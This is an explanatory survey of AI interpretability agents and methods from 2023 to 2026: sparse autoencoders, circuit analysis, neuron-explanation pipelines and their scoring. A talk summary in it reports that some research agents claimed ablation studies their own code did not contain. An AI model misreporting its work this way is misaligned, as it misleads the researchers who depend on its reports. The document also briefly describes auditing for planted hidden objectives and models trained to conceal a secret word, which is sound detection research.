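# Measured progress of AI interpretability agents, 2023 to 2026

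## What an interpretability agent is and what it is tested on

An interpretability agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with software tools, that studies the workings of another neural network, called the target model. It chooses experiments to run on the target model, reads the results and revises its account of what some part of the model does. Interpretability agents are one branch of automated interpretability, the use of AI systems to explain the inner workings or hidden dispositions of a neural network.

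Interpretability research exists because nobody decides what the individual numbers inside a neural network mean. Engineers write the training procedure, which then adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the outputs are good. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares studying these networks to neuroscience. Experiments are far easier on an artificial network, because a researcher can record every neuron at once and silence or stimulate any of them. Even so, a careful study of one small mechanism can occupy several people for a long time, which is the main reason for trying to automate the work.

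### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total that later layers take as input. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP, and its activation is one number that varies from token to token.

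Some neurons might be easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron that activates strongly at the word "blue" and barely elsewhere, and that shifts the model towards or away from blue-related ideas when a researcher changes it. One could reasonably say this neuron stands for blue. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call them polysemantic. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

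The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more patterns than it has neurons by spreading each pattern over many neurons, so each neuron serves many patterns. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, and it cannot be the only cause. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a network has one neuron, either on or off, and four signals, A to D, that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always has two candidates left, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though this network has no superposition.

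If single neurons are the wrong unit, a better one may be a direction in the space of activations, that is, a particular mixture of many neurons. A feature, in the sense used by most of the work on interpretability agents, is such a direction, one that responds to some recognisable pattern. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. In symbols,

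x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the list of activations at one token, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction and each f says how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately and penalises it for using many nonzero f's at once. The penalty is essential. The list of directions is usually longer than x itself, so without it the autoencoder could simply copy its input and learn nothing of interest.

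Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from an MLP layer with 512 neurons. The autoencoder they studied most closely split the neurons into 4,096 features, including separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. According to Anthropic, a human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much more interpretable.

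An autoencoder's features come without labels. Somebody has to read the passages where each feature is active and write down what those passages have in common. Doing this for the four thousand features from one layer of a toy model already takes a lot of reading, and autoencoders for large models yield millions of features.

### Circuits and causal tests

A list of features shows what information is present in a model, but not how the model uses it. To learn that, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of attention heads and MLP layers that together carry out one task. (Some researchers build circuits from features instead.) *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-head circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose a passage mentions "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "Mr",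 "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after "Mr D". The first head has recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, the second head uses that record to raise the probability that "urs" comes next.

Watching the two heads' activations can show only that they correlate with this behaviour, not that they cause it. A causal test changes a component's activation and checks whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts. The crudest causal test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. If ablating the second head stops the model from favouring "urs", then the head was necessary for the behaviour.

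For this test, the researcher must replace the removed activation with something. Using zero can mislead, because the component may never have output zero during training, and any damage may then reflect later layers receiving unusual input more than the loss of the component. An average over many inputs is safer, but Rai and colleagues point out that if a component's normal activations lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre, where no normal activation falls. The most careful version uses the component's activation from a different, ordinary input.

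Activation patching uses that borrowing in a more informative experiment. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital city of France is", where it answers "Paris", and saves all the activations. They then run it on "The capital city of Italy is", where it answers "Rome", but replace one component's activation with the value saved from the French prompt. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which country the prompt is about. Repeating the swap for other components shows where the information travels in the model.

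Steering is another kind of intervention. The researcher adds a direction to the model's activations while it generates text, to change what it writes. The direction may be a feature from a sparse autoencoder or come from contrasting examples. Barez and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives way when the patient objects that it was probably only stress. To correct this, the researcher records the model's activations on pairs of sentences, where one sentence stands by an assessment and the other abandons it, and averages the difference. Adding this average difference to the activations at every step of the reply should make the chatbot stand by its first advice. However, a direction extracted from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks.

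### Three levels of autonomy

Systems that automate this work differ in how many decisions they take over from people. The least autonomous are fixed pipelines, in which people choose the evidence and a language model only writes or scores the explanation. OpenAI's 2023 neuron explainer is the best-known example. A typical pipeline collects the texts on which a feature is most active, asks a language model what they have in common, and records the answer. Barez and colleagues call the language model in such a pipeline an "Investigator Agent", although it only examines the evidence it is given. Most comparisons between systems need a narrower definition, in which an agent is a system that chooses its own experiments.

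At the middle level, a person hands over one component and the agent decides how to study it. One example is the system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which was built to explain the parts of circuits that other researchers had already located. Its backbone (the language model that drives it) is Claude Opus 4.1, and its scaffold (the surrounding tools, prompts and loops) lets it patch activations, see which tokens an attention head attends to, and read off an intermediate layer's next-token predictions. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses to explain them, and requests further experiments, giving its reasons. It stops when it is ready to state a final hypothesis, which took an average of 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component.

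Unlike a pipeline, an agent at this level can invent new inputs. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. To test whether one head in this circuit responded specifically to acts of giving, the agent wrote a sentence in which Sarah merely talked to someone. A language model that receives a fixed batch of results cannot check a hypothesis this way. MAIA, which studies image models, also works at this level. So does InterpAgent, the system presented in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), which ties every hypothesis about a feature to a concrete test and records the outcome.

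The most autonomous systems carry out a whole study. They receive a question, or only a model, and must produce a plan, experiment code and a conclusion. General coding agents can already attempt this. Tan (2025) observed in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that Claude Code or Gemini will search a model for a circuit if told to. He called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and the claims can be tested causally. He thought the difficulty had moved from running the experiments to trusting the reports, because some agents claimed ablation studies that their own code did not contain. Auditing agents, which search a model for undesired objectives or behaviours, also usually begin without a component to explain.

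An agent at any level above the pipeline may use white-box tools, which read or change the target model's internals, or black-box tools, which only converse with the model or sample from it. An agent with only black-box tools cannot identify which mechanism produces a behaviour, but it can still describe the behaviour well enough to predict what the model will do next, which is enough for some purposes.

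### How researchers mark these systems

Nobody knows the true function of most neurons in an ordinary language model, so researchers cannot compare an explanation directly with the right answer and have had to find substitutes.

The oldest substitute in work on language models is to test how well an explanation predicts activations. A second language model, which sees the explanation but not the neuron or feature, estimates how active that neuron or feature will be on each token of new text. The correlation between the estimates and the real activations is the simulation score. If the explanation is "French text" and the feature is active on French passages and inactive on others, the score will be high. A high score shows that the explanation predicts when the feature is active on the test texts, but it does not show how the feature affects the model's output.

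Another way to test an agent is to give it a circuit that human researchers have already analysed and check whether it reaches the same account. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published analyses, using another language model, GPT-5, to match the agent's descriptions with the published ones. Agreement shows that the agent can reach the same account as experts, but not that the experts were right or that the agent's experiments led it there. The agent may instead remember the published analysis. Claude Opus 4.1, asked about the indirect-object circuit without running any experiment, could name its attention heads and their roles from memory.

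Researchers can avoid both troubles by building the answer into the target. One way is to write a short program and compile it into the weights of a network, so that the circuit is known exactly. Another is to train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, called a planted behaviour, such as a tendency to recommend one company's products, and then ask an agent that hasn't been told about it to find it. Success here shows that the agent can find the kind of thing researchers put in, but not that it would find an objective that arose in ordinary training, which may be weaker or take a form that nobody thought to plant.

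The remaining measure is causal effect. Barez and colleagues define a component's necessity for a behaviour as the share of the model's performance lost when that component is ablated. If a model completes 90 sentences out of 100 correctly, and only 18 after the ablation, the necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when everything else is ablated instead, so a model that still completes 45 sentences gives a sufficiency of 0.5. Specificity is the extent to which an intervention leaves other behaviours unchanged. *Towards Monosemanticity* adds a criterion for the explanation itself, which is that a feature's effect on later layers should fit the description of when it is active. For example, turning up a feature labelled "Hebrew text" should make Hebrew more likely. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023)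 applied causal tests to the indirect-object task, and its features located the causes of the model's answers more finely than earlier ways of dividing up the activations. A large causal effect shows that a component matters to the behaviour on the tested inputs, but not that the component's description correctly explains how it matters.

Researchers have published these kinds of scores since 2023, but the tasks, target models and scoring rules vary from one study to the next. The scores are needed to estimate how fast agents' results are improving, after allowing for those differences, and what that rate implies about whether automated interpretability will be dependable before or after AI models reach dangerous-capability thresholds. These thresholds are levels of ability, defined by a developer or a public institute, at which a model could help cause severe harm. The order matters because,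 as Barez and colleagues note, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. If models reach the thresholds first, developers will have to judge their most capable models largely by how those models behave in tests. The two developments are not independent. InterpAgent's developers expect agents like theirs to improve as language models improve, and those improvements also bring models closer to the thresholds.

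## How a language model explains a neuron and scores the explanation

The usual way to score a written explanation of a neuron comes from a fixed pipeline that OpenAI released in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then to score the explanations. Later pipelines changed nearly every part of the procedure but mostly kept its main idea of judging an explanation by how well it predicts activations.

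### Explain, simulate, score

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary written for a university class, describes how OpenAI's team used GPT-4 to explain a neuron in GPT-2. The team ran GPT-2 on 50,000 text excerpts and kept the 20 on which the neuron was most active. GPT-4 then received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Explanations based on random excerpts were worse.

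Next, a second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, estimates the activation at every token from the explanation alone. Each estimate is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives to each. If it gives 7 and 9 a probability of 50% each, the estimate is 8.

Finally, the pipeline compares the estimates with the real activations. If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens, the score is the Pearson correlation:

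r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Suppose a neuron responds to colour words, and its activations on "A fast red or blue car" are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0. Given the explanation "colour words", a simulator might predict 0, 0, 7, 0, 7, 0. The formula gives a score of 65.3/√(67.3 × 65.3), or about 0.99. With the broader explanation "adjectives", the simulator would also predict 7 for "fast", and the score would fall to 49/√(67.3 × 73.5), or about 0.70. So an explanation that is wrong about one of the three words it picks out can still get a fairly high score.

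The correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of the predictions. If the simulator added 3 to every number in the better list, predicting 3, 3, 10, 3, 10, 3, the average would also rise by 3, so every difference sᵢ − s̄ and the score would stay the same. Predictions with a high score therefore rise and fall with the neuron's activations but may be far from their actual values.

OpenAI's team considered a causal test to be the better standard. In this test, the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's activations while GPT-2 runs, and the score is

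1 − (change in GPT-2's output with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

where the change is the average distance between the old and new next-token probabilities. Perfect predictions change nothing and score 1, while predictions that are no better than the neuron's average score 0. Running this test on every neuron would have cost too much, so the team mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

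The explanations scored poorly, averaging 0.151 according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI reported explanations scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, and considered most of these neurons not very interesting.

The neurons' low scores could mean that GPT-4 was bad at explaining or that most neurons have no short explanation. One of the team's experiments suggests that the second reason was a large part of the problem. The researchers started from a random direction in the activations of layer 10, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, and then adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better. After repeated rounds, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This comparison is biased because the procedure chose the directions for their scores. But it shows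 that GPT-4 could explain and simulate a direction well when the direction had a simple meaning, and this result is one reason later pipelines turned to the features of sparse autoencoders.

OpenAI hoped that explanations would improve as language models did. More capable explainers did raise the average score, but slowly, and GPT-4 still did worse than people. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise its explanation also helped. But scores dropped sharply for larger target models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Better explainers may therefore not raise scores if the models being explained also grow.

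### Sampling many explanations

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, rebuilt the pipeline in October 2024 and described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Neurons in this model can have negative or positive activations, so the pipeline describes the two separately. One neuron's activation, for example, is most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and most positive on words like "Eastern" and "east coast".

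Their most effective change was to generate many explanations and keep the best. The explainer saw a slightly different set of excerpts each time, to vary its guesses. For one neuron, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The weak explanations included phrases like "specific terms related to technical information", while the best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". A single attempt would probably have produced a weak explanation. Asking the explainer to reason step by step, or giving it more worked examples, lowered the scores, which the researchers attribute to less varied guesses. Variety therefore seems to matter more here than careful reasoning.

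OpenAI's simulator would have been too slow to score dozens of candidate descriptions per neuron, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to output the activation at every token directly. Training such a simulator well requires accurate descriptions, which the researchers lacked, so they trained it in two stages. They trained a first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to pick the best description of each neuron in a new sample, and trained a second simulator on those. The second simulator ranked the candidates on 20 high-activation excerpts and five random ones, which the explainer had not seen.

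The last step was distillation, which means training a model to produce in one attempt what previously took many. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They then sampled 25 candidates from the fine-tuned model for each end of every neuron. Explaining and scoring all the neurons cost about $16,000 for the explainer and $5,200 for the simulator, or $0.046 per neuron. With 50 candidates per neuron, writing and scoring each one cost less than a tenth of a cent.

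More sampling has diminishing returns, and the researchers measured how quickly they diminish. The average score of the best of k candidates followed a power law with a ceiling, a curve of the form

S(k) = S_max − c·k^(−p)

where S_max is the ceiling and c and p are positive constants. If p were 0.5, for example, it would take four times as many candidates to halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. A curve fitted to k up to 25 correctly predicted the scores for k from 26 to 50. Distillation raised the ceiling as well as saving samples: the original GPT-4o mini would need about 150 candidates to match the distilled one at 50. A further round of distillation, into Llama 3.1 8B, helped much less.

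On a test set of 100 neurons, the chosen descriptions averaged 0.61, about four times OpenAI's 0.151. About half of that difference disappears with a change of simulator. The new simulator was trained on descriptions written by a similar explainer, and when Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 70B, prompted in OpenAI's way, the average was 0.38. Some of the remaining difference may come from the different target model and texts.

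### Detection and fuzzing

A few months before Transluce's release, the open-source research group EleutherAI proposed scoring explanations without simulation. Its researchers were studying sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on most text, and thought that an explanation mainly needs to distinguish text where a feature is active from text where it is not.

Detection tests an explanation on whole passages. A language model receives the explanation and five short excerpts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature explained as words for American football positions, specifically the tight end. The model should pick an excerpt about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

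Fuzzing tests whether the explanation identifies the right words. Every excerpt activates the feature and has some tokens marked, either those where the feature is active or randomly chosen ones. The model must identify which excerpts are marked correctly. For example, it should accept a mark around "tight end" and reject one around "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches. An explanation that conveys only the topic, football, could do well on detection but badly on fuzzing.

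Both tests need only a short answer for each group of excerpts, whereas simulation needs a number for each token. EleutherAI estimated the cost per million features at the prices of July 2024:

| Task | Prompt tokens | With GPT-4o mini | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the explanation | 963 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

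Simulation costs nearly 38 times as much as either alternative with both models. EleutherAI put the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would cost about $200,000.

Fuzzing and detection do not measure quite the same thing as simulation. Across 600 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation with simulation of 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing is probably closer because, like simulation, it depends on individual tokens. The disagreement may come partly from simulation, which has a known bias towards explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is just "the word 'stop'", the simulator will mark every "stop" and can still get a high correlation. Detection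 has a milder form of the same problem, because randomly chosen excerpts seldom contain "stop" and so seldom expose the error.

Paulo and colleagues also questioned the practice of showing the explainer only the excerpts with the highest activations. The resulting explanations were specific and described those excerpts well but failed on text where the feature was weakly active. Explanations based on a sample from the whole range of activations did better, though some were too vague to be useful. Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with a stronger explainer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised scores only slightly, although the researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama.

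All of these scores concern the text that activates a feature, but some features are easier to explain by their effect on what the model writes. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but no simple description fits the text that activates it. For such features, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring. They steer the model with the feature, show the resulting text to a second language model, and measure how much more probability the second model assigns to the explanation than it does after reading ordinary output. Steering strongly enough can make any feature look meaningful by forcing the same few words every time, so scores are comparable only between interventions that change the steered model's output probabilities by the same amount. With that control, features from a trained autoencoder, including many that were unexplained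 according to the text-based scores, scored higher than random directions.

### Explainers that read activations directly

The explainer in all of these pipelines works from examples of text. By 2026, several groups had trained language models to take a feature's direction or a complete list of activations as input and describe it in words.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train an explainer from a copy of the target model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They give it a prompt containing a placeholder token and add the feature's direction to the activations at that position, after the second layer. The explainer first learns from explanations on Neuronpedia, a public library of features whose default explanations come from GPT-4o mini. It then writes six explanations for each new feature. Another language model writes four texts to match each explanation, and the researchers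 run the target model on the texts to measure how active the feature becomes. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write the explanation whose texts produced the highest activation, and less likely to write a plausible alternative whose texts produced lower activation. The researchers did two rounds of this scoring and training.

For one feature, the explainer first wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences written from that description activated the feature strongly. After the second round, its explanation specified shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, including the cancellation and fate of ships. Every test sentence then activated the feature strongly.

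The main measure is generative accuracy, the share of ten newly written sentences that bring the feature to more than half of its highest recorded activation. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer reached 46%, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations, 39% for GPT-5's and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. SAEExplainer beat the best alternative by 3 to 9 percentage points in all six combinations of model and layer that He and colleagues tested.

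This is a good result for explainers built on models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, but the test closely resembles the training reward, although the researchers used new features and different prompts to limit the overlap. Still, when they let the explainer choose among more candidates, generative accuracy rose while the output score fell. The output score measures whether a judge can tell, from the explanation alone, which of three sets of texts came from steering the model with that feature. Selecting for high activation seems to favour narrow explanations that describe a reliable trigger but omit part of what the feature does. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, the output score was only 38%, compared with 33% for guessing.

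In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a similar injection but no reward from activations. They fine-tuned only the layers after the point of injection, using up to 48,000 features with Neuronpedia explanations that had passed a quality filter. They then measured how often a language model judged the new explanation of an unseen feature to agree with Neuronpedia's. The best version, built on Gemma 3 27B, scored 52.3% on features that met the same quality standard as the training data and 56.1% on features that met a stricter one. It scored 80.5% on a third set, drawn from the features treated as most important in the autoencoder's training. Without training, the same model scored between 1.2% and 2.5%, and 1,500 training examples were enough to raise the score on the first set to 36.4%.

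One practical advantage is that researchers no longer have to run the target model over a large body of text to explain a new autoencoder's features. The trained explainer worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer without further training, agreeing with the references on 56% to 66% of features. It could also describe features from a smaller Gemma model after the researchers fitted a linear map between the two models' activations. But agreement was lower in later layers. With 12,000 training examples, it fell from 48.1% at layer 16 to 24.5% at layer 53.

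These percentages measure how well the explainer imitates the older pipeline, including its mistakes. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer gives "forever", the word on which the feature is consistently most active. An explanation that differs from the reference can therefore be better. The filter also removed features without a clear pattern, so the results give little indication of how often the method would succeed on an autoencoder's full list. There is no direct comparison with SAEExplainer, because the two groups used different models and He and colleagues had not released their trained explainers.

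Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need neither a list of features nor reference explanations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer receives the target model's complete activations at one token and describes them in English. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to recover the original activations. If h is the original list of numbers and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

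FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Unlike the correlation in OpenAI's pipeline, this measure does penalise a prediction that is off by a constant.

Both models start as copies of the target, but the verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received an internal activation as input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes fixing this by first fine-tuning both models on pairs of activations and summaries, with Claude summarising the text leading up to each activation. After this fine-tuning, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic trained these systems for three of its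 models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

A description can carry enough information to rebuild an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details were common but usually related to the subject of the text. For example, a description of an activation from text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions.

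They also tested one description causally. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and asked it to write the second. The verbalizer's description at the end of the first line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Steering the model with the difference between these activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is reasonable evidence that the description had picked up a real plan, but it is imperfect because some of the new lines were incoherent.

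Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied these systems to lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also took models trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs and verbalised the difference, which revealed the word in most cases. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) addresses the false details by splitting the work between two models. One reconstructs the source text from an activation without access to the questions, and the other answers the questions using only that text.

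## Whether high-scoring explanations are true

OpenAI's team took a simulation score of at least 0.8 to mean that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Such a score doesn't establish whether the neuron responds to other texts that fit the explanation, or whether it affects the model's output as the explanation suggests. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined both questions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They counted about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL with scores this high, while OpenAI counted just over 1,000.

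### All and only the texts described

The first test used 300 of these neurons, chosen at random. Huang and colleagues read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on every text that fits the description and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron is active on every text that fits, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. To test whether it is active on nothing else, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words that activated it fit the description.

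On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fit its explanation (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones carried information, but false positives and false negatives were both common.

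Some errors point towards a better explanation. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the day names that did not activate it did not follow "on". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about equally active on words like "major" and "drastic". Most of the unexpected activity, however, came from words that were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect if the neurons are polysemantic.

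An explanation with these errors can still get a high simulation score because OpenAI's pipeline tested each explanation on five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. The five high-activation excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake shows only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. This explanation would therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

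Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, a strict standard for explanations written from the strongest activations. Within the 300, the simulation score had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1), but all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

Some explanations are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", so it is unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

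### Whether the neuron has the described effect

For the causal test, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27% of OpenAI's explanations. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as naming a country's capital. They then used activation patching. For example, patching the year neurons from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001.

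The researchers patched the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations for each concept and compared them with an equal number of random neurons. On most tasks, patching either group changed the answer about equally often. For numbers, the neurons with high-scoring explanations did better than random ones but far worse than a third group, chosen because their activations correlated with the concept in the test inputs.

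This failure is partly due to the choice of neurons as the unit of study. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect description of one neuron might fail this test. But the third group also consisted of neurons, and its success shows that the activations contained information about which neurons mattered. The explanations had lost most of that information, and using them to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

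### What a feature does to the output

Autoencoder features present the same difficulty as neurons, because most pipelines still describe a feature only from texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on phrases about Amazon winning a game and "a full out bidding war". An explainer given these texts describes the feature as being about bidding and offers in a competitive context. But when the feature is active, it makes the model more likely to write "war". Combining the texts with this effect gives the better description that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "culture war".

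Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions with an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. The output test uses the same three-way choice as SAEExplainer's output score. A judge matches the description to one of three sets of texts, two of which come from steering the model with random features, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

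They also tried two methods that require little compute and describe a feature without collecting texts that activate it. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into next-token scores, and lists the tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses. Token change amplifies the feature on a few random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. An explainer then turns either list into a description. The table gives the share of descriptions that passed each test for autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, taken from the running total between layers, and for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

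| Evidence given to the explainer | Gemma features, input test | Gemma features, output test | Llama neurons, input test | Llama neurons, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6% | 49.2% | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Token change | 44.7% | 54.9% | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three | 66.6% | 64.9% | 86.2% | 41.8% |

Choi and colleagues had described the same Llama neurons by sampling many explanations and keeping those that best predicted activations. Their descriptions passed the input test 89.8% of the time, more often than any others, but passed the output test only 39% of the time, not far above guessing. Selecting explanations this way had done little to make them describe the neurons' effects.

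The gap is not universal. For autoencoder features in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 71.8% of the time, as often as those based on token change and more often than those based on vocabulary projection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call their output test fairly noisy. They compared the input and output descriptions of a sample of 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests. They judged the two descriptions similar for 41 features and found no clear relation for 13. For the rest, one description was broader or the two covered different aspects of the feature.

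Looking at outputs can also reveal features that a collection of texts misses. Some features in Gemma 2 2B are called dead because none of Neuronpedia's texts activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of dead features and used their output-based descriptions and tokens to write prompts. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the residual stream (the running total between layers) and 9% of those in MLPs.

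### Features of models that have learned nothing

Another way to check a scoring method is to apply it to a model that cannot have learned any concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the explanations by fuzzing.

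For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the random versions scored worse relative to the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in scores between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which the trained model received new random noise in place of each word, even when a word was repeated. The control scored close to chance, so the fuzzing test can detect a complete absence of structure.

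The random models' features mostly respond to single words. For example, one is active on "papers", and its explanation is correct. Such features may exist because a random network preserves patterns already in its input. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse z. Heap and colleagues use small artificial examples to show that random networks might also make activations sparser, but they do not determine which cause matters more.

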